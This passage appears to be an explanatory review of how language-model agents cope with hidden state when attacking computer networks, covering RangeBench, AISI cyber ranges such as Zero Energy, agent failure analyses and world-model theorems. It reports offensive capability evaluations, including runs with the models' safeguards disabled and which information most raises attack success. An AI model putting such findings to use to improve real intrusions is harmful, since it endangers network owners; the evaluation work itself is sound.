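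0.01 × 0.9 ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

In *Tractable Defense Against Advanced Persistent Threats in Networks*, Collins, Paarporn and colleagues (2026) study a defender with alarms of this kind. With 30 computers that may each be infected or clean, there are 2³⁰, or about 1.1 billion, possible states and as many choices of which computers to clean. Their method keeps one probability of infection for each computer instead of one for each state. This makes the calculation manageable, but it is exact only if the infections are independent, which they are not when an infection spreads between neighbours.

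In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) built an emulated plant in which three computers can control two water tanks. The attacker finds a computer, scans it, breaks in, learns how it controls the tanks and then tampers with them. The defender sees only the number of packets passing between parts of the network, which includes normal traffic. The defender can wait, reset one computer or tank, or reset everything. Each reset carries a penalty, but the penalty for a tank under the attacker's control is much larger.

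The model has 7,500 states. The researchers recorded traffic for 40,000 periods of 30 seconds, or about 14 days, to learn what the defender would see. Measuring every combination of state and defensive action would have taken roughly 100 million periods, so they assumed the traffic depended only on what the attacker was doing.

An exact Bayesian update was too slow, so one version of the defender approximated its belief with 500 sampled states. Two other versions received only the latest packet counts or the last four sets. The researchers ran each version 20 times against each of three kinds of attacker. The version with a belief did best every time, and did almost as well as a defender that could see the whole state. Having four sets of counts instead of one didn't help. The defender had trained for this plant and these attackers, so the results don't show how it would handle an unfamiliar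 attack.

A reset also lets the defender reduce uncertainty without observing anything. It restarts the computer with a new address and new passwords, which in the model always removes the attacker. Similarly, someone who has lost a house key can change the locks without finding out who has it.

A defender can also test a guess about the intruder by simulation. In *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026), a language model proposes a sequence of attack steps that could explain the alerts. The system runs those steps on a copy of the network and compares the results with what the defender observed. If they don't match, the model revises its guess.

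### Contested networks and contested scenes

These cases support only the narrower claim that contested networks can be as hard to observe as physical scenes. Without an opponent, an agent can usually recheck a fact just before using it, and the fact will rarely change in between. Gray failure is an exception because it can mislead an observer even when there is no opponent, but physical machines have hidden faults too.

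Opponents also make physical scenes harder to observe, so a contested network should be compared with something like a battlefield. The network may still be harder to observe, because a defender can copy a server exactly and move it by changing a setting. This conclusion is inferred from how the defences work, since none of these experiments put the same agent in both environments.

An intruder also may not know whether anyone is actively defending a network. A quiet network may have no defender, or it may have one who is watching and hasn't yet responded.

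## How much does hidden state hold back language-model agents?

Researchers can measure how much hidden state hinders an agent by revealing some of it and repeating the attack. If the agent does no better, lacking that information wasn't what stopped it. A fair test needs many networks, because any single one might have an obvious way in. Until recently, researchers had only a few ranges with several machines, because experts had to design each range.

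### Telling the agent more

*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that builds such ranges automatically. The software combines 239 small environments, each with one publicly known flaw, into networks with three layers. An attacker has to take over a machine in the outer layer, use it to reach one in the middle layer, and then go from there to the target. A language-model agent with written instructions for each flaw tested 1,840 of these networks, and the researchers kept the 1,148 in which it succeeded. The resulting test, RangeBench, contains 287 sequences of flaws, each set in four networks of different sizes.

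Four models then attacked every network without the instructions. They had one attempt at each of three levels of information, with a limit of one hour and 300 turns. At the lowest level, a model received only its objective and the address of the entry point. The next level added the topology. The highest level also included the services the target machines ran, the flaw each one had and the credentials the model would need. The table shows the percentage of attacks that reached the final target.

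| | Address and objective | Plus topology | Plus services, flaws and credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

Knowing the topology raised success by only 2 to 5 percentage points, while also knowing the services, flaws and credentials raised it by another 17 to 36. A map of the network may not help an attacker much without some idea of which machines are vulnerable. But the researchers always revealed the topology first, so the results don't show how much the topology would help a model that already knew the flaws.

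The gain from the topology could also be due to chance. Four networks with the same flaws are not independent tests, so Jiang and colleagues count each of the 287 sequences as one observation. They calculate a 95% margin of error with a cautious formula called Hoeffding's bound:

√(ln(2 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2 × 287)) ≈ 0.080

This gives a margin of 8 points either way for a single success rate and 16 points for the difference between two conditions. Jiang and colleagues don't apply these margins to the information levels, but the gain from topology would fall well inside the 16-point margin. The gain from the remaining facts exceeds 16 points for every model, though only just for GPT-5.6-Luna, at 16.9. The formula relies on very few assumptions about how the results vary, so the true margins are probably narrower.

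The researchers also kept records of how far Kimi-K3 got in its attacks. These cover slightly different sets of runs from the main results, and they show where the missing facts mattered most:

| What Kimi-K3 knew | Took the first machine | Reached the target | Reached the target after taking the first machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address and objective | 46.3% | 15.1% | 33% |
| Plus topology | 52.5% | 19.9% | 38% |
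| Plus services, flaws and credentials | 73.7% | 55.7% | 76% |

With less information, Kimi-K3 was less likely to take the first machine, and its chances of finishing the attack after that fell even more. With full information, it finished about three-quarters of the attacks in which it had taken the first machine, compared with a third when it had only the address and objective. The networks it could enter without the extra information were probably easier, so the real effect may be larger. An agent also has to explore again after each foothold, with less of its hour left.

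Even with full information, Kimi-K3 failed in 44% of attacks. In Zhang, Huang and colleagues' room-exploration experiment, models with the true map made few mistakes, but an attacker that knows about a network's flaws still has to exploit them. Some state may also have remained hidden, such as whether the captured machine lacked a necessary tool or a network rule blocked the connection back to the attacker. Either problem can stop an exploit that normally works.

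The differences between levels are more informative than the models' absolute scores. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that models anyone can download, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by four to seven months. GPT-5.6-Luna's score may also understate its ability, because it tended to stop early and the researchers counted refusals as failures.

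### What naming a flaw gives away

The highest level of information gives models more than hidden state. The flaws in RangeBench became public between 2010 and 2026, so the models may have read about many of them during training. Telling a model that a machine has a particular flaw reveals a fact about the network, but it can also prompt the model to use what it learned about that flaw. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate these two effects.

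Some simple algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose an attacker finds out what it needs to know about the machines with probability f, and then carries out the attack with probability e. Without help, it succeeds with probability f × e. Full information raises f to 1, and naming the flaws may also raise e to a higher value, e′. For Kimi-K3, this gives

f × e ÷ e′ = 15.4 ÷ 55.7 ≈ 0.28

The estimate of how often Kimi-K3 found what it needed on its own depends on how much naming the flaws also helped it exploit them. The estimate is 28% if naming them didn't help with exploitation, 41% if it made success at that stage one and a half times as likely, and 100% if it made success 3.6 times as likely. In the last case, hidden state didn't hold Kimi-K3 back at all. That is hard to believe, but the success rates alone don't rule it out.

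Testing more levels of information could narrow the range. Researchers could give a model the name and version of every service without mentioning any flaws, which would reveal the configuration but leave the model to work out the weaknesses. They could also list all 239 flaws without revealing which machines have them. That would draw on the model's knowledge of those flaws but reveal very little about the network.

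Agents may be much better at exploiting flaws they are already familiar with. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post about an OpenAI model, reports that the model scored 100% on the ExploitBench test but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit, so familiarity may not explain the whole gap.

No experiment could completely separate facts from knowledge, because an agent can use a fact about a network only if it knows what the fact implies. For example, a version number is useless to an agent that has never heard of the program.

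### More machines to look through

RangeBench also varies how much there is to search by placing each sequence of flaws in networks with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible machines. These networks differ only in the machines that play no part in the attack. The table compares the smallest networks with the largest, again at the highest level of information. Tool calls and times are medians.

| | Success | Tool calls | Minutes |
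|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 60.8% → 50.2% | 104 → 177 | 33.2 → 56.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.1% → 36.0% | 110 → 189 | 34.4 → 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.9% → 30.6% | 114 → 198 | 35.7 → 63.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 29.0% → 19.2% | 70 → 106 | 19.0 → 35.0 |

Success fell by about 10 points, while tool calls rose by 51 to 74%. The drop is within the 16-point margin, but it is unlikely to be due to chance because success fell at each of the three increases in network size for all four models. The extra work was modest for a sevenfold increase in machines. Kimi-K3, for example, made 73 more calls in networks with about 43 more machines, or fewer than two extra calls per added machine.

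These figures probably understate how much network size matters to an agent that starts with no information about the network. The models already had information on which machines had the flaws, so they could have ignored the rest. A model with only the entry address would have to consider every machine.

The one-hour time limit may have caused part of the drop. On the largest networks, the median run lasted 60 minutes for GLM-5.2 and nearly 64 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (recorded times include delays that didn't count towards the limit), so many of these runs must have used nearly all their time. The same limit applied to models that had to discover everything for themselves. RangeBench therefore measures how much a model can find and exploit in an hour, which may be much less than it could in a day.

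### Finding a fact and failing to use it

An agent can also fail because it forgets a fact it discovered or never acts on it. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 failed runs by five automated testing systems. The targets ranged from single web applications to GOAD, a practice network of five Windows machines. Two researchers independently labelled the cause of each failure and then settled their disagreements.

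| Cause of failure | Share of the 200 runs |
|---|---|
| Missing tool or badly formed command | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| Forgot something it had found | 18% |
| Committed to one route too early | 16% |
| Poor balance between gathering information and attacking | 12% |
| Completed separate steps but failed to connect them | 12% |

The last four causes add up to 58%. Deng and colleagues describe them as failures of planning and of keeping track of the state that occurred even though the agents had the tools and knowledge they needed. For example, some agents found a password while scanning but had lost it by the time they needed to log in, which left them in much the same position as if they had never found it.

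An agent deciding when to stop scanning can commit to a route too early or scan for too long. The POMDP planners of Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann calculate when a scan is worth running, but a language model has to judge this itself. Deng and colleagues argue that language-model agents do this badly because they can't estimate whether a route will take 3 steps or 30.

The overall figure of 58% depends on the mix of targets. Better tools resolved 68% of failures on the web applications, which usually took one to three steps. On GOAD, where an attack takes five to ten steps across several machines, 79% of failures persisted whatever tools the agents had. The labels also describe what an agent did wrong, so they can't show how often a run failed because a fact was too well hidden.

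The researchers' remedy was a system that estimates the difficulty of each route during the attack, based on how many steps probably remain, how strong the evidence for the route is, how much of the model's input space is already full, and how often similar attempts have worked. It drops routes that look hopeless and stores its findings outside the model's input. Adding the difficulty estimates cut the rate of planning and tracking failures from 58% to 27%. The rate of tool and knowledge failures didn't change, so the agents seem to have succeeded in the runs where they avoided planning and tracking failures, rather than failing in another way. On GOAD, the complete system took over four of the five machines, while earlier systems took over at most two.

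Deng and colleagues expected these failures to persist as models improved. Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, give some reason to doubt this. In a newer testing system, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in all 17 counted trials on three deliberately vulnerable machines. In an older system, a different model, Kimi K2.5, solved one machine every time but never solved the other two, where it completed about half of the steps.

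The perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers left out runs that ended because of a crash, a refusal, or a budget that ran out while the agent was still making progress. Each target was also a single machine, so the agent didn't have to discover a network behind it. All three machines have public walkthroughs, which are a bigger problem here than public descriptions of flaws because they give the hidden state of the particular machine, not just an explanation of how a program can fail. If Claude Opus 4.8 had read the walkthroughs in training, very little was hidden from it.

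Lovelace and colleagues also tested whether forgetting limited these agents by giving both systems an extra record of everything the agent had already examined. The record didn't improve either system's results. The newer system already kept its findings in a database and never repeated a search task with the same objective, so the record had no forgetting to prevent. The older system failed mostly because it used its findings badly. In one run, it found a file whose name was the password it needed, but it tried the file's contents as the password and then spent about ten rounds guessing.

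The newer system had more trouble with Enigma, a machine that offers several services and takes many more steps to break into. In three exploratory runs with Claude Opus 5, the agent used all 60 of its decisions each time without gaining a foothold. Each run included more than 50 tasks for examining or testing the services, but two runs included no attempt to exploit one, and the third included only four. The agent kept breaking its investigation of the same two services into smaller questions. Although it had kept all its notes, it made the mistake that Deng and colleagues describe as gathering information without acting on it.

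### The AI Security Institute's ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds ranges that take much longer to complete. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* quotes AISI's description of the attack as 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, that would take people an estimated 20 hours.

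Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in April 2026. The Decoder reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes), and results were still improving when the budget ran out. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges.

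In May, AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI's results, which include the first completions of Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. In December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest range so far.

| Published | Range | Model | Complete successes |
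|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Later version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Later version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

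The rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones is not strong evidence by itself. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the later one would get at least six of those by chance about 18% of the time. The Zero Energy results are much clearer, though 12 successes in a row are still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%.

Small improvements at each step can produce large jumps in results like these. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, a model that completes the whole range 30% of the time would succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time (0.3^(1/32)). To complete the range 60% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 98.4% of the time. A sudden rise in complete successes therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has gained a new ability, such as a better way of finding hidden facts.

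Results from shorter tasks fit this pattern. Irregular, a company that evaluates models' cyber capabilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol already averaged 94% on individual network attack tasks, compared with 100% for GPT-6 Astra. On tasks about finding and exploiting flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 85% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra completed it in every run that finished.

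### A network with no planted route

In earlier AISI ranges, the designers planted a chain of weaknesses for the model to find. This makes the hidden state easier to guess, because an agent that recognises an exercise can assume a route exists and look for the kind of weakness that designers like to include. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberate route.

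AISI's hardened cyber range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate account-management systems for its corporate, management and research sections. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that each model started on one machine with network access but no company credentials. Its only instruction was to obtain the research section's main administrator credential, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. That is about as little information as the models had at RangeBench's lowest level, where Kimi-K3 succeeded 15.4% of the time.

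Time is one likely reason for the difference. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and that the median was 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model would have finished within RangeBench's one-hour limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so an attacker could afford to let an agent search for days.

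The models seem to have spent much of this time investigating. According to AISI's technical report, which Zorz quotes, they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. On Enigma, Claude Opus 5 also chose actions for the information they would reveal, but the Astra models went on to use the results.

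Several conditions made the task easier than attacking a well-run company:

- A mistake in the router's settings let the model send messages that appeared to come from inside the network. It could therefore reach protected internal services without first taking over any of the machines that faced outwards. This gave it much of the benefit of an internal foothold that AISI had not intended it to have.
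- The machines had automatic protection software, but no person or AI system responded to the attack.
- AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections, which didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or leftover old equipment.
- AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so the results don't show what the public versions would do.

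The router mistake matters most for the question of hidden state, because it let the model examine the internal services from where it started, and RangeBench suggests that agents do much worse after the first foothold. The results therefore show that the model could work out how unfamiliar, well-protected services behaved, but they are weaker evidence that it could find its way inwards through a network one foothold at a time. The Last Ones tests that ability more directly, although on a network with planted weaknesses.

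The absence of defenders also matters, because it let agents gather information with almost no downside. AISI says the ranges it used earlier in 2026 had neither active defenders nor any penalty for setting off alerts. Attackers did much worse when Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested them against active defenders, though mostly because the defenders blocked their access.

Within those limits, the Zero Energy runs show that hidden state doesn't stop the newest models from breaking into a network when they have enough time. Nobody told them which machines were vulnerable or how, and no public walkthrough existed. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret because it may not have found the facts it needed, or it may have found them but lacked the Windows and cryptography knowledge to use them.

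AISI could test this by taking the notes from a successful run, removing the methods of attack, and giving GPT-5.6 Sol the remaining facts about the network. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they gave models the record of another program's exploration. If GPT-5.6 Sol then solved Zero Energy, it had previously failed because it couldn't find the hidden facts. If it still failed, the models would differ mainly in what they know about software flaws or in how well they plan.

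## Does acting well under hidden state require a world model?

The range results also bear on an argument that language models won't become dangerous:

1. To act capably in an unfamiliar environment, an agent needs a world model.
2. Language models have no world model.
3. Language models therefore can't become capable general agents.
4. Only a capable general agent could do harm on a large scale, so language models won't.

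### Who holds the argument

LeCun accepts the first three steps. Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026) summarises his view that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence because they can't plan or predict the consequences of their actions. He still considers them superhuman at translation and some coding, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

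In April 2026, Yann LeCun dismissed the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability as "BS from self-delusion", according to TelecomLive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. He was replying to Aisle, a security company that said smaller, cheaper models could do much of the same analysis. That argument is separate from the one about world models, and it isn't very reassuring. Schneier (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, also reports Aisle's result, but concludes that the security problem is far greater than one company and one model.

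Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also thinks world models are key to artificial general intelligence, according to Marketplace (2025). In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, he defines them as persistent, stable and updatable internal representations of things in some part of the world. He argues that language models have none, and his main example is chess. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. A computer scientist got OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, to play illegally within four to six moves. Chess has no hidden pieces, so the models failed to track a state that the moves fully determined.

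But Marcus thinks the lack of a world model makes language models more dangerous, because they can't reliably follow their own safety rules. LeCun made a similar point in the lecture reported by Brown University, saying that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous". Both warnings are about unreliable systems rather than the competent ones in the fourth step. An agent could be able to break into a company's network even if it were too unreliable to be trusted with it.

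Marcus also played down the Mythos results in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He objects that the test had a protection called sandboxing turned off, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors. None of these reasons involves world models. The four-step argument therefore combines claims that people make separately, and neither LeCun nor Marcus used it in these reactions.

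### Two opposite uses of hidden state

A sceptic can use hidden state to extend the argument about physical environments to networks. LeCun's exception for code and mathematics wouldn't cover an unfamiliar network, because an intruder can't read most of the relevant state. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* holds that acting competently when state is hidden requires an internal belief about the possible states and a way of updating it. If that is right and language models lack both, they should fail in networks as they do in physical environments such as kitchens.

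However, GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's Zero Energy range in all 12 runs. Either it had something that functioned as a world model, or the task didn't require one. Either way, the sceptical argument's prediction is wrong for an unfamiliar network that nobody is actively defending, although it could still be right for environments where language models fail.

### What the theorem proves

*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This world model is an approximation of the transition function T. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth n is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent with failure rate δ achieves every goal up to depth n with at least (1 − δ) times the best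 possible probability.

The proof recovers T from the agent's choices. Suppose a login attempt works with probability 0.3, and a researcher gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can start with action a and then succeed in at most k of its next ten attempts, or start with action b and then succeed in more than k. The probability of at most two successes is 38%, and the probability of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent will therefore start with b when k is 2 or less, and with a when k is 3 or more. The switch at 3 out of 10 shows that the login works about 30% of the time. The researcher can repeat this for every state, action and possible next state.

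For an event with true probability p, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.22 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. So only agents that can handle very long goals must have an accurate model. Even these agents may know little about rare events. At depth 101, the limit for an event with probability 0.01 is about 0.015, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

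Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action doesn't need to learn T. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered T with low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

The theorem assumes that the environment is finite, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Networks often break the last condition, since an intruder who sets off an alarm can't make the defender forget it. The theorem also requires full observability. Richens and colleagues write that it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible in a partially observed environment.

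The theorem also applies to agents that pursue many goals in one environment, whereas AISI gave its models a single goal. Completing Zero Energy 12 times doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, so it can't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra has a world model. The theorem supports the sceptic's claim that general agents need world models, but doesn't establish whether language models have them.

### Extending the theorem to hidden state

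*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to partially observable environments and to agents that choose actions at random, provided δ is below one half. The extended theorem holds even when every state looks the same.

This is possible because the goals refer to the true state and the agent has unlimited time. For the goals in the proof, an optimal agent can compare two probabilities to choose its first action, then move at random. It has to know the transition probabilities, but it never has to work out which state it is in, and it may achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for taking longer might make the theorem false. If the goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying environment. A real intruder has limited time and usually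 needs to recognise the target, so the true-state version doesn't fit networks well either.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting that is a closer match, in which an agent enters one of several environments and has to find out from experience which one it is in. If two environments lead to the same visible state but require different actions there, the memory of any near-optimal agent must differ between them.

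Suppose two companies have identical login pages that accept different passwords, and using the right one is worth 100 points more than using the wrong one. The agent always reaches the page, by which time discounting has reduced rewards to 80% of their original value. In each company, its average score is at most 10 points below the best possible. The theorem then gives a minimum difference between the agent's memories in the two companies:

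1 − 2 × 10 ÷ (0.8 × 100) = 0.75

This is a total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. At 0.75, someone who saw only the agent's memory could identify the company at least 87.5% of the time if the two companies were equally likely.

A language-model agent can meet this requirement with a plain transcript of its session, without calculating probabilities, because the transcript already differs between two networks that have given different replies. The theorem therefore shows that the agent needs a record of the relevant facts. To show that someone could reconstruct T from the agent's memory, Yamin and colleagues also have to assume that the memory contains enough information to estimate the value of actions for many other goals.

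### Succeeding without a world model

In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent can keep looking at its surroundings instead of representing them. Success in a network might not require a world model either. An agent could do well because it knows how people usually set up networks, can make many attempts, or keeps good notes.

Researchers could test the effect of prior knowledge by building networks with unusual configurations and including a clue to what is different. In the example from Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, a protection setting can block both exploit A and exploit B, so if A fails, B is less likely to work. An agent that tracks this hidden setting will skip B unless a clue shows that A failed for another reason, while an agent that follows a habitual order will try B either way. If an agent changes its behaviour in response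 to clues in invented configurations, its memory of common networks can't fully explain that behaviour.

Trials that take few resources are a plausible explanation because language models have done best where such trials are possible. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper on world models as an intermediary between agents and the real world, describes agents as superhuman in games, mathematics and coding, but says these successes haven't carried over to areas where each action takes more resources, such as robotics and scientific experiments.

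A limit on attempts would help separate guessing from inference. Suppose a host has 100 equally likely configurations, each requiring a different exploit. An agent that only guesses will eventually succeed if it has unlimited attempts, but it has a 3% chance with three. If it uses its observations to narrow the possibilities to four, three attempts give it a 75% chance. AISI's range had no penalty for setting off alerts, so success alone doesn't rule out trial and error. The hypotheses and experiments AISI described are better evidence of inference.

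One way to test whether an agent has a world model is to ask it for a conclusion that its notes imply but don't contain. This would reveal more than deleting the notes, since an agent with a world model also needs to remember what it has observed. Suppose the notes say that hosts C and D came from the same template and that C has an outdated program. An agent that only looks up facts will find no entry for the program on D, but one that models the hidden state should expect the program there too, and should become less sure if it learns that somebody has since reinstalled D.

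An agent with a world model would also use prior knowledge and notes, but these alone don't give an agent a way to work out what new evidence implies about facts it hasn't observed.

Marcus gives a database of people's addresses and telephone numbers as an example of something that tracks part of the world. An agent that stores hosts and their settings in a database keeps a similar record, though outside the language model. Marcus regards external tools as only a partial workaround for what the model lacks, but it makes little difference to a network's owner which part of the attacking system tracks the hosts.

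### How well language models predict digital environments

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested prediction directly by asking language models what five text environments would return after an action. The environments simulate household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), an online shop (WebShop) and calls to software tools (StableToolBench). A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly.

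| | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7% | 56.8% | 17.7% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0% | 73.1% | 49.1% | 56.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on each environment | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% | 48.9% |
| Consistency of the trained model over whole tasks | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.67 | – |

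The researchers let agents attempt whole tasks inside the trained model's simulation, then replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. Consistency is the success rate of these replays divided by the agents' success rate when they worked in the real environment from the start.

In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the predictor received a full description of the starting state, which could include the contents of closed drawers. Because this description supplied much of the hidden state, the nearly perfect scores mostly measure knowledge of how the environment responds. In TextWorld and WebShop, the predictor had to infer what was missing, but those environments were also harder in other ways, since TextWorld can describe one state in several ways and WebShop's search results vary widely.

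The low consistency in WebShop came mainly from those search results. When the simulation started with real ones, consistency for a GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The trained model predicted what would happen after a search much better than it guessed what was in the shop's catalogue, which it had no way to infer.

*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on websites and desktop programs. Given a screen and an action, the models had to choose the true next screen over a similar one from the same session. Three models from 2024 and 2025 were right 77 to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also wrote complete plans for 40 tasks, and another language model judged that only 50 to 65% of the plans matched the correct procedure.

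When the models received relevant tutorials, 85 to 95% of their plans matched the correct procedure. But the judge used tutorials to define that procedure, so a model could have improved its score by copying. The effect on actual tasks is more convincing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 28.5% of a sample of OSWorld tasks on its own, 31.2% when it simulated actions without tutorials, and 38.5% when tutorials guided the simulations.

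Without tutorials, simulating more than two steps ahead stopped helping agents and then made them worse. With tutorials, they did best simulating about three steps ahead. Tutorials mainly explain how a program works, so the experiment tests knowledge of the rules more than the ability to infer hidden state. StateAliasBench tests hidden state more directly, though on phones rather than networks.

An agent in a network rarely has to predict many steps without feedback, because it gets a reply after each command. Prediction matters more before an action the agent can't undo, such as one that may set off an alarm. Li and colleagues tested a similar case in WebShop, where buying the wrong item ends the task. All seven agents succeeded more often when they could simulate a purchase up to four times before making it, but the gains were usually small. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 61%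 to 65%.

An agent can have access to an accurate simulator and still not use it well. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine models that process images and text try actions in an exact copy of their environment before taking them. Some models used the copy in fewer than 1% of cases. In tasks such as navigation and moving objects, most models did slightly worse on average with access to the copy, although the GPT-5 models did not.

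### Why skill in networks may not carry over

A model of one environment can be useless in another. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. An agent that succeeds in many networks may know a lot about networks but still know nothing about what happens when someone tilts a full cup.

Language models also have advantages in networks that they would lose in a kitchen. They can observe a network through text, and in Zhang, Huang and colleagues' experiment, the strongest models scored much lower when they explored the same rooms through images instead of text. A robot must also deal with friction and slipping, which manuals rarely describe in enough detail, and it can't practice lifting glasses thousands of times without breaking some.

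Some abilities might still transfer, such as choosing an action for the information it will reveal. Li and colleagues found that training one predictor on several text environments together improved its predictions, particularly in TextWorld and WebShop. On StableToolBench, which has a different structure, that predictor did worse than one trained only on StableToolBench. All five environments used text, so these results aren't evidence of transfer to cameras and motors.

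The lack of transfer also weakens the sceptical argument. A language model's failures in a kitchen are weak evidence that it will fail in a network, because the two require different knowledge. For the same reason, the fact that a system is not a general agent is weak evidence that it is not dangerous. A system that can break into hospital networks could do a great deal of harm even if it could never learn to do household tasks.
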